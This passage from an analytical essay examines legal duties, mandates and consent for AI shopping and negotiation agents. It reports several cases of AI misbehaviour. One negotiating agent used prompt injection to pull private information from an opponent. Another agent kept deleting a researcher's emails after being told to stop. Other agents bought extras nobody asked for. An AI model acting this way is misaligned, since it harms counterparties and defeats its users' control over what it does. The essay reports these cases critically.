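Lange argues that fiduciary law can hold a company to what it has led people to rely on, even where its terms disclaim any such duty. A similar question has come up in finance, where Anthropic says its tool for financial advisers will not explicitly give investment advice (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic has built a Claude tool for financial advisers*). But the EU's markets regulator takes the view that a firm can implicitly present an investment as suitable for someone. Courts could likewise give more weight to what a shopping agent does for its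 user than to what the terms call it.

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could also accept duties in its own contract, even if the model's developer disclaims them. Loyal Agents recommends terms that promise defined duties such as loyalty, care and confidentiality. None of the four products it reviewed had such terms. The traveller would probably not read those terms either, but could sue if the company broke them.

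### European proposals

The European Law Institute's Model Rules would impose some of these duties by law. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles, with duties scaled to the size of the business. Article 12 would require suppliers to disclose conflicts of interest. Article 15 would require a supplier that learns a trading partner is problematic to warn its users. For example, if many travellers complained that one company never paid refunds, the agent's supplier could not continue booking with that company without warning users.

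The confirmation option in Article 6 provides much stronger evidence of consent than the objection option, because a traveller who confirms a booking has at least seen a message about it, while one who doesn't object may not have.

The institute's interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, also called for protection from manipulation and for disclosure of the parameters an assistant uses. If the traveller knew that the agent ranked holidays by price and then by review score, they could see that it ignored refunds.

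Sophia Tang also told the European Law Institute's webinar that some liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. The opposing argument is that suppliers are best placed to prevent mistakes and to insure against those they can't prevent. The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* covers consumer as well as business deals and gives the project's end date as March 2027.

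In its July 2026 paper, CERRE goes beyond disclosure and suggests a duty of "loyalty by design". This would require a provider to build the agent so that commercial ties don't distort its choices, whereas a disclosure rule lets it distort them and tell the user. The paper also makes these proposals:

- Agents that act without a human checking each deal should have to meet stricter design rules than those that ask first.
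- An agent might have to stop for confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product, a safeguard the paper calls a "circuit-breaker".
- Rules should vary with the type of agent. One built into a phone's operating system could become the only route through which its owner shops, so it needs closer control than an independent agent that people can easily replace.
- The technical standards through which agents trade should carry legal protections. An agent that never sees a withdrawal button, for example, would need an equivalent command for cancelling a contract.

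CERRE's members include companies as well as regulators, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series. Its author, Christoph Busch, also helped draft the Model Rules. Busch argues that waiting is now riskier than acting early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after their market had settled. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed four months after the paper, would not impose a general duty of loyalty. A provider could still favour the hotel that pays it if it discloses the payment and the user confirms.

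Britain has relied on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents and consumers in 2026, but it creates no new duties. According to the lawyers Davey and Derkacz, its message is that businesses can't excuse a breach of consumer law by pointing to their agent's autonomy or technical complexity.

### The dispute over information fiduciaries

Lawyers have already debated a similar question about social networks. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries". These companies would owe users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, but narrower ones than a doctor owes patients, because people don't expect a search engine to look after their health.

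Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), objecting mainly that loyalty to users conflicts with some companies' business models. A company such as Facebook earns its money by holding users' attention and selling access to it, and its directors owe duties to shareholders who want that money. Full loyalty to users would require the company to give up much of its business. Courts would be reluctant to order that, so they would probably settle for a weak version of the duty. Khan and Pozen feared that the weak version would make the companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning certain business models.

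Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, and a duty to users would be another law. That seems right, but it doesn't address the concern that judges would weaken the duty.

The objection is weaker against a shopping agent. The traveller asks the agent to represent them in a deal, much as they would ask a broker, whereas nobody asks this of Facebook. A provider can also charge users a subscription and take nothing from sellers. But Khan and Pozen's argument applies almost unchanged to a provider that depends on commissions.

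Lange argues that a fiduciary must eliminate such conflicts, neutralise them or stop acting. In the holiday example, the provider could eliminate the conflict by refusing all commissions, or neutralise it by passing the $145 on to the traveller, so that it earns the same whichever holiday they take. If it would do neither, it should not be choosing holidays for people.

### What the other side is owed

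The seller has not hired the traveller's agent and can't expect loyalty from it. But a system that favoured principals in every way would fail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer has no duty to get the other side a good deal and generally needn't volunteer facts that would help them. But the lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact. This is a sensible minimum for AI agents, since agreement based on a lie is not meaningful consent. Under this rule, an agent could call a flat lovely, but it could not say the flat has no damp if it knew otherwise.

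An AI agent should tell people that it is an AI. People bargaining with software may want to know, because software doesn't tire and may keep everything they write. The EU's AI Act generally requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The institute's earlier principles on automated decisions, which Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists, also include disclosing that the process is automated.

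Disclosing that an agent is an AI can disadvantage its user, since the seller can then block the agent or quote it a higher price. That is a reason to restrict what sellers do with the information, but it doesn't justify letting agents pretend to be human.

Suppose a seller's agent bluffs, saying "she won't take less than $9,500" when she would take $8,000. Under the lawyers' rules, this usually doesn't count as a false statement of material fact, because by convention nobody takes such claims literally. Experienced lawyers understand that convention, but a person bargaining with an AI may not, and could reasonably assume that the AI is reporting a limit someone has set.

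Providers could adopt a stricter rule without giving up much. An agent can decline to state its limit or just make an offer, and neither is a lie. The program that captured 70 percent of the available gain in Liu's test did so by sharing useful evidence, appealing to a higher level when a company claimed its offer was final, and not revealing its limit. Bluffing can also hurt the person it is supposed to help. If the buyer could pay at most $9,200, the claim about $9,500 might prevent a sale that both sides wanted.

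**Using the other side's mistakes.** In 1986 the Bar Association advised that a lawyer who notices the other side has accidentally left an agreed clause out of the final contract should point it out. An agent should do the same with a missing zero or a duplicate order. Its principal seldom loses much by this, because courts may refuse to enforce such a deal. The agent doesn't have the same duty to correct a poor bargain, because someone who agrees to pay more than they needed to has misjudged the negotiation but still knows what they are agreeing to.

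Colliander reports that in one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information. Planting instructions in an opponent's software is more like a lawyer breaking into the other side's office to find a figure than reading one the other side carelessly disclosed. Providers should prohibit prompt injection even when the user asks for it.

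### Loyalty and fairness in one negotiation

Nadia is selling her car through an AI agent and would accept $8,000. Tom is looking for a car through his own agent, and Nadia's is worth $10,000 to him. Early on, Tom's agent writes that he can pay up to $10,000 and needs the car by Monday for a new job. Nadia's agent now has several choices.

| What Nadia's agent does | Price | Nadia gains | Tom gains |
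|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the difference | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Uses what Tom's agent revealed | $9,900 | $1,900 | $100 |
| Does the same and denies a gearbox fault that costs $1,500 to repair | $9,900 | $1,900 | −$1,400 |

The lie is clearly wrong. Tom would have paid at most $8,500 for a car with that fault, so he has agreed to a deal he would have refused had he known about it. If Nadia's agent says nothing about the gearbox, the lawyers' rule may allow it, at least until someone asks. A careful buyer's agent should always ask about known faults. The seller's agent would then have to tell the truth or conspicuously avoid the question.

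The choice between $9,000 and $9,900 is harder. At $9,900 Tom gets a small share of the gain, but he knows the price and what he is buying, and he would rather have the car than not. His consent is as informed as it would be at $9,000. The lower price may be fairer, but Nadia's agent would be giving away $900 of her money.

The case for a purely partisan agent is strong here. Nadia asked for someone to represent her, and an agent that might be generous on her behalf is hard to trust. The agent also can't judge fairness well, because it may not know whether Tom is far richer than Nadia or whether his agent invented the new job. If agents gave way to hard-luck stories, other agents would quickly learn to tell them. *AI Agents and the Law* takes roughly this position, that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law.

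Partisanship works less well when the two sides have very unequal representatives. Tom lost his bargaining position because his agent revealed his limit, and he may never find out. Project Deal suggests that people with weaker models lose money in this way without noticing. Over millions of deals, the losses would fall mostly on people who couldn't afford a better agent.

But it makes more sense for Tom's provider to put this right than for Nadia's agent to do so. Tom's provider failed to keep his limit confidential, so it should compensate him, perhaps for the $900 he lost compared with an even split. That would give it a reason to fix the fault for every user. If Nadia's agent bargained less hard, it would help Tom only this once, at her expense. Nadia can still tell her agent to offer a fair price, as some people will, but her provider shouldn't make that choice for her without telling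 her.

The argument assumes that different companies represent Nadia and Tom. In Project Deal, Anthropic's models represented everyone, and a few providers may one day act for both sides in much of everyday trade. If Nadia pays a shared provider $200 a month and Tom pays nothing, the provider has an obvious reason to let Nadia win. A law firm usually can't represent both sides in a negotiation, or needs informed consent from both to do so. A strict ban on AI providers doing this would be impractical if two strangers used the same app, but the provider could keep their information separate and give both the same quality of agent. It should also tell them that it represents them both.

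### Must a company deal with a buyer's agent?

An agent can't do much for its user if sellers refuse to deal with it. The Amazon case shows that a company may object even when its own customer sent the agent. An early version of the European Law Institute's rules, presented at the University of Reading (2023), would have given consumers a right to use digital assistants and barred traders from blocking them.

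In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells an AI service that negotiates with car dealers, says he doesn't think every business should have to negotiate with every agent. A dealer may check that a real customer has authorized the agent, for example. But he thinks a dealer that would give a person a written price should need a compelling operational or security reason to refuse the same price to that person's agent.

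Shefska has a commercial interest in this answer, but the answer is reasonable. A shop doesn't have to haggle with anybody, and a ticket seller has good reason to block software that reserves 500 seats at once. But a dealer isn't justified in ignoring agents only because their users compare prices. The case for allowing agents is stronger when a customer can't easily use the website alone, perhaps because they are blind. CarEdge is also building systems that let dealers supply price and stock information to agents. A company that works with both sides has to be especially clear about whose interests its negotiator serves.

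### Asking lawyers, and testing agents

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to know how lawyers serve a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

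Anthropic is reportedly working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should check with its user and how to make agents sceptical of their opponents without making them paranoid. An agent can fail by believing an invented deadline or by distrusting an honest seller and walking away. Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney.

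Lawyers are a useful model for honesty, but not for everything Anthropic needs. A lawyer can lose their licence for lying, usually meets the client, and handles a limited number of cases. A provider may run millions of negotiations at once, so a small flaw in its rules could do far more damage than one dishonest lawyer.

Human representatives often have to qualify before they can act for others. In its Project Swap report, Anthropic compared AI agents to American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price and pass licensing exams. According to Colliander, the researchers suggested that AI agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

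Certification could cover the general duties. An independent body could run tests like Liu's and refuse to certify an agent that reveals its users' limits too often. It would have to retest the agent after each update, since a new model can behave differently under the same product name. It would also have to keep some tests secret so that providers couldn't train their agents on the answers.

The test of understanding would have to happen separately for each client. The agent could predict which of two options the user would prefer, ten times over, and the user could then answer the same questions. Suppose it needs eight matches to pass. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time would pass about 93 percent of such tests. One that is right 61 percent of the time, as in Project Swap, would pass about 18 percent. (This treats the ten answers as independent, which they wouldn't quite be.)

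A test of whether an agent understands what a traveller wants from a contract would have to include questions such as whether they would give up a refund to save $100, not just questions about beaches and hotels. A traveller whose father is ill would then have to consider that trade before the agent could make it for them.

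## How should people authorise an AI agent, and when should mandatory protections replace consent?

A mandate is the set of instructions and limits that define what an agent may agree to. The traveller's "under $3,000" is a very basic mandate that limits only the price. A fuller one could also set terms for refunds and data sharing before the agent starts looking, but few people want to spend as long instructing an agent as the job itself takes.

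### What a mandate can contain

A fuller mandate for the holiday might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | For the holiday | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $3,000 in total, including fees | The card company rejects a larger payment |
| Forbidden terms | No extras, no automatic renewals | A program checks the order before the agent accepts it |
| Standing preferences | Refuse data sharing the trip doesn't need | The agent applies them to every offer |
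| Approval | Ask before giving up a refund | The payment stays blocked until the traveller answers |
| Record | Keep the terms, the questions and the answers | The provider and the seller each store a copy |
| Time to cancel | Prefer free cancellation for a day, and report the booking at once | The seller's terms or the law |

Most of these limits should work even if the language model doesn't follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

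An outside check still has to identify what it should block. Yan tested software that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a single "never" rule would cover a whole category. The software failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools.

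A mandate should also specify what the money is for. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Similarly, an agent that books a $2,700 holiday could add a $180 insurance policy the traveller never wanted and still stay within the budget.

A right to cancel lets the traveller judge an actual booking instead of an imagined one. Under a 2011 US rule, airlines must let customers hold a fare or cancel free of charge for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure. EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases, but not from hotel stays or flights on fixed dates. A 24-hour right to cancel is of little use if the agent reports the booking two days later.

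### How many questions are too many?

The largest study of approval fatigue involves programming. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

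Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But smaller studies found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three said they read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports, 31 of which involved requests that showed a command without explaining its effect. A box asking "Accept terms and conditions?" also fails to explain the effect of agreeing.

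People object more often when they review a whole plan. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably edits, but edits still suggest that someone read the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin, another coding agent, among the systems that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. An AI travel agent could likewise show its plan, including the refund rule and any extras, before it books anything.

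Letting people write rules in advance seems like another way to reduce the number of questions. In Yan's experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond its job. For example, it added $12 travel insurance and read the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an AI model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

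The people who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of the unwanted ones, compared with 54 percent for those who relied on the AI model's flags and 40 percent for those who had written rules. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had decided very little in advance. When the assistant did ask them, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Among rule-writers, the insurance got through 61 percent of the time when it came up, compared with 35 percent among people who decided on everything. Perhaps the rule-writers relaxed because they thought their rules were protecting them.

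The session took about 11 minutes and no real money was at stake, so the result can't show how people would answer after hundreds of questions. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that a mandate should encourage firm answers such as "never buy extras", which settles whether to buy the insurance, rather than "ask me about spending", which postpones the decision.

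A rough formula can help decide which questions are worth asking. Let a be the chance that the person really considers the question, p the chance that they would object, L their average loss if the agent went ahead anyway, and c the cost of interrupting them. The agent should ask if

a · p · L > c.

Unnecessary questions make important ones less useful because people pay less attention to each. In the earlier example, giving up the refund to save $100 cost a traveller with an ill father $190 on average. Suppose one traveller in five is in that position, half of them consider the question properly, and an interruption costs $2. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $190 = $19. If the agent has already asked 50 trivial questions and only 5 percent now consider the question properly, asking is worth $1.90, less than the interruption costs.

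### Mandates that a seller can check

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, turns a mandate into a signed record. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 companies supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets a user approve each purchase or sign limits in advance. With limits, a purchase works like this:

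1. The agent drafts limits based on what the user asked for.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a digital signature.
3. The agent finds a holiday, and the seller sends a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs for that order and passes on the user's limits with it.
5. The seller's software checks that the order is within the limits, and the payment companies do the same for the payment.

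The records can show that the traveller approved certain limits and that the order fell within them. If the traveller's ban on non-refundable fares were among the signed limits, the seller could no longer say it didn't know about the ban. The protocol allows such a limit, but developers would have to define it first.

AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into limits. If an agent records only the price, the mandate will still be valid but will cover only the price. The screen is meant to obtain "informed user consent", but the protocol doesn't test whether the user understood what it showed. It also leaves open how courts or card companies should use the records in a dispute. AP2's developers say work on the standard will continue at FIDO, an industry group best known for login standards.

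### A record of the fine print

The Legal Context Protocol records the terms themselves. The American Arbitration Association, which runs arbitrations for a fee, launched it in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM and Wayfair among the founding contributors, though a contributor doesn't necessarily use the protocol in its own sales.

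A seller posts its terms at a standard web address. The agent downloads them and computes a "fingerprint", a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the text. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and both sides keep the terms. A draft of the specification from before the launch describes four levels:

- At level 1, the agent can find the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as acceptance.
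- Level 2 adds the fingerprint, which proves what the text was.
- Level 3 adds a digital signature, which proves that the agent's key accepted that text at a particular time.
- Level 4 adds details about disputes, such as the governing law and whom to contact.

The fingerprint would help customers most when a company changes its terms, because few people keep the old version. Level 1 helps them much less. It resembles a browsewrap, which courts usually refuse to enforce. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding decision settles how the law on browsewraps applies to agents.

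The same appendix describes a level 3 signature as "attributable explicit consent". That is too strong for the holiday example, since an agent can sign an arbitration clause the traveller has never heard of. The appendix's statement that the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry" is more accurate. The appendix also states that a signature doesn't establish whether the agent had authority.

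Under Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, a buyer can cap the price and length of a commitment and list acceptable courts, arbitrators and countries. Suggested reasons to ask a person for approval include a large commitment, a new seller or an unfamiliar arbitrator. PYMNTS describes the protocol as halting expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, while the association says it doesn't block or slow deals. The descriptions differ because the pause comes from the buyer's settings, which the standard recommends but doesn't require.

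These settings apply to separate data fields, not to the contract's wording. Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* recommends this because a seller could hide instructions to the agent in the wording, or disguise an unusual obligation as boilerplate. The settings could catch the arbitration clause in the holiday contract. But the draft's list of typical settings doesn't include data sharing, so they could miss the data-sharing clause.

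The security guidance also requires that the document an agent shows its user be identical to the one it signs, but most people will read only the agent's summary. The record should therefore include that summary, any question the agent asked and the user's answer.

### When the person proposes the terms

IEEE (2026), the engineering body, has published a standard that reverses the usual roles for privacy terms. Under IEEE 7012, also known as MyTerms, the person or their agent offers the company one or more ready-made agreements from a list kept by a neutral, non-business organisation. The company can accept one or decline. If it accepts, both sides sign the agreement and keep matching records. The approach resembles Creative Commons, whose standard licences let artists choose how others may use their work.

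A traveller could choose one agreement, such as a ban on any data sharing the trip doesn't require, and their agent could offer it to every travel company. The traveller would make a real decision about the term, only once, and the company rather than the traveller would be given a standard form. Because the lists of agreements are short and public, journalists and consumer groups could explain each one.

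The standard covers only privacy and does not cover negotiation. It does not oblige companies to accept the terms, and a company that profits from selling data has little reason to accept them unless many customers insist or the law requires it. Adoption is at an early stage, and the organisers of a May 2026 workshop, CPDP's *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*, were still looking for companies that might deploy the standard.

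### Model terms for when an agent goes wrong

Even if a record shows that an agent broke its mandate, someone still has to bear the loss. Model terms that the European Law Institute is developing with UNCITRAL would settle in advance who does. The May 2026 draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner covers deals between businesses. Each side promises to use an agreed kind of system and to set it up as the contract requires, and accepts the basic rules on validity and attribution in UNCITRAL's model law.

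The draft offers four options for unexpected results. Under the simplest, the business isn't bound by them. Two others also require it to object promptly, and one of these states that a business that doesn't object in time stays bound. Under the fourth, the business can object but is released only if the other side agrees.

The parties can also choose what "unexpected" means. One definition covers any action outside the limits the user has set, such as buying a non-refundable fare the traveller had ruled out. But a traveller who looks at the booking only after falling ill may be too late to object. In a consumer contract, the seller would choose whichever option suited it best unless the law specified one.

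The drafters say that consumer versions would need changes to satisfy the law on unfair terms. The institute plans to produce such versions and has extended the project by four months beyond its original end date of November 2026. The European Commission has also sought experts to help develop model terms and guidance on AI-driven contracts, according to *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

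### What to ask the traveller

Of the holiday's three terms, the refund is the one most worth a question. It can involve the full price of the trip, and the traveller knows things that the agent doesn't. The question should name the amounts and prompt the traveller to think of reasons they might cancel:

> This holiday costs $2,900 with a full refund if you cancel, or $2,800 with no refund. Could anything stop you from going, such as illness in the family?

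The two buttons could read "Keep the refund: $2,900" and "No refund: $2,800", in the same size and colour. The agent could also explain that paying the extra $100 breaks even if the chance of cancelling is about 1 in 29. If it can't find a refundable holiday, it should tell the traveller that they would lose the whole price if they cancelled, and ask whether to book or keep looking.

A standing instruction works well for data sharing. When the traveller first sets up the agent, it could ask: "May I let companies pass your details to advertisers?" If the traveller says no, the agent refuses optional sharing and prefers sellers that don't require it. It should ask again only if every suitable holiday requires sharing, and it should then name the data, for example: "All the holidays in your budget let the company give advertisers your email address and travel dates. Do you still want to book?"

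The agent usually shouldn't ask the traveller about the arbitration clause, because the traveller can rarely do anything about it. If a similar holiday lacks the clause, the agent should ask: "This company doesn't let you take a dispute to court. A similar trip without that rule costs $15 more. Which do you prefer?" Otherwise the agent can mention the clause in its report.

### The case against relying on consent

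Better mandates still depend on people making good decisions about terms. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to inform people regularly fail. Lawmakers like these laws because they seem cheap and offend almost nobody. But each notice takes attention away from the others, and simpler wording doesn't make the decision itself less complex. Approval requests from AI agents can accumulate in the same way.

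Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that people usually want advice rather than data. A loyal AI agent could give such advice, so their criticism applies more to agents that pass every decision back to the user than to agents that decide well. Their argument doesn't imply that governments should write the terms, since they think a failed disclosure law sometimes needs no replacement.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that most consent to data use is a fiction, but that requiring full consent every time would be impractical. He concludes instead that the law should treat this consent as "murky", somewhere between valid consent and none. A click would give the company only limited permission, and the company would have to ask for it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks.

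Solove's approach works well when an agent clicks to accept terms. Selling the travel dates to advertisers would go beyond what murky consent allows, even if the agent had signed a contract that mentioned it. The duties he proposes would also protect a traveller whose mandate didn't mention data sharing.

Lawmakers have several ways to protect people that don't depend on what they understood:

- **Mandatory terms** apply whatever the contract says. Under the EU's rules on package holidays, for example, travellers can cancel before departure, and the organiser may keep only an appropriate fee.
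- **Default rules** apply unless the parties choose otherwise. Since 2010, American banks have had to get a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card purchases.
- **Bans** make a term void. A 2016 American law did this to clauses in standard-form contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews.
- **Withdrawal rights** let people change their minds, as with the EU's 14 days for online purchases.

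Default rules are the weakest of these when a company wants customers to opt out of them. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Lauren Willis describes how banks persuaded many customers, especially those who overdrew most often, to accept overdraft fees. AI agents could strengthen defaults, because an agent with a firm instruction doesn't give in to repeated requests. Persuasive sales chatbots could weaken them for people who shop without an agent.

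### Objections to mandatory protection

The most common objection to mandatory protections is cost. Suppose the law made every holiday refundable. Half of all travellers have a 2 percent chance of cancelling, half have a 10 percent chance, and the company can't resell cancelled trips. At $2,900 a trip, refunds would cost an average of $174 per booking. If the company adds that to every price, the first group pays $174 for a right worth $58 to them, and the second pays $174 for a right worth $290. If refundability were optional, each group could buy what suits it.

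Such transfers can also go from poorer people to richer ones. Ben-Shahar makes this argument about access to courts, which he expects wealthier and better-educated customers to use more, while everyone pays for it through higher prices. The strength of this objection depends on who uses the right and how much of the cost companies pass on.

Companies don't always pass the cost of mandatory protections on to customers. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied a 2009 American law that limited some credit card fees. They estimated that the law saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year, and found no sign that banks made up for it with higher interest or less lending. The law also required banks to show customers how much they would save by paying off a balance within 36 months. That disclosure raised the share of customers who paid at that rate by only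 about half a percentage point. Credit cards may be unusual because fees that customers overlook face little competition, but the same is true of unread contract terms.

Regulators also know less about costs than companies do, and less about customers' preferences than customers do. They can ban a useful term by mistake or leave an outdated rule in place for years. Companies can respond to a ban with a new term that does much the same thing. If AI agents offered thousands of people a real choice between two versions of a term, regulators could use the agents' records to see which version people preferred and at what price. They would need to obtain this evidence without exposing individual customers' choices.

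Lawmakers can also block a rule that has good evidence behind it. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule against arbitration clauses that stop customers of banks and lenders from joining class actions. Congress overturned it before companies had to comply.

### Which terms suit which approach

Choice works best when people want different things and can judge what a term is worth to them. Mandatory rules make more sense when hardly anyone would knowingly accept a term, or when it harms people outside the contract.

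| Kind of term | Example | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| People differ and can judge it | A refund right on a holiday | A question with a price for each option |
| A person wants the same every time | Sharing data with advertisers | A standing instruction, with "no" as the legal default |
| People can judge it only after trying the product | A pair of headphones bought online | A withdrawal right |
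| Hardly anyone would accept it knowingly | A clause forbidding honest reviews | A ban |
| The harm falls partly on other people | A clause preventing class actions | A mandatory rule |

The holiday's arbitration clause belongs partly in the last row. For one traveller, the right to sue may be worth only a few dollars, because most trips go well. But the threat of lawsuits discourages the company from cheating its other customers, and a traveller who gives up the right for a $15 discount has no reason to consider that benefit to others. Travellers as a group could therefore end up worse off even if each of them makes a fully informed decision.

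Lawmakers can protect the right to sue without abolishing arbitration. Under a 2013 EU directive, a consumer's agreement to use an out-of-court procedure isn't binding if it was made before the dispute and takes away the right to go to court. A 2022 American law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite an earlier arbitration clause. In both cases, people can still choose arbitration once a dispute has arisen. By then, the traveller would know what had gone wrong and how much money was involved, and could ask an AI agent for advice on whether to choose arbitration.
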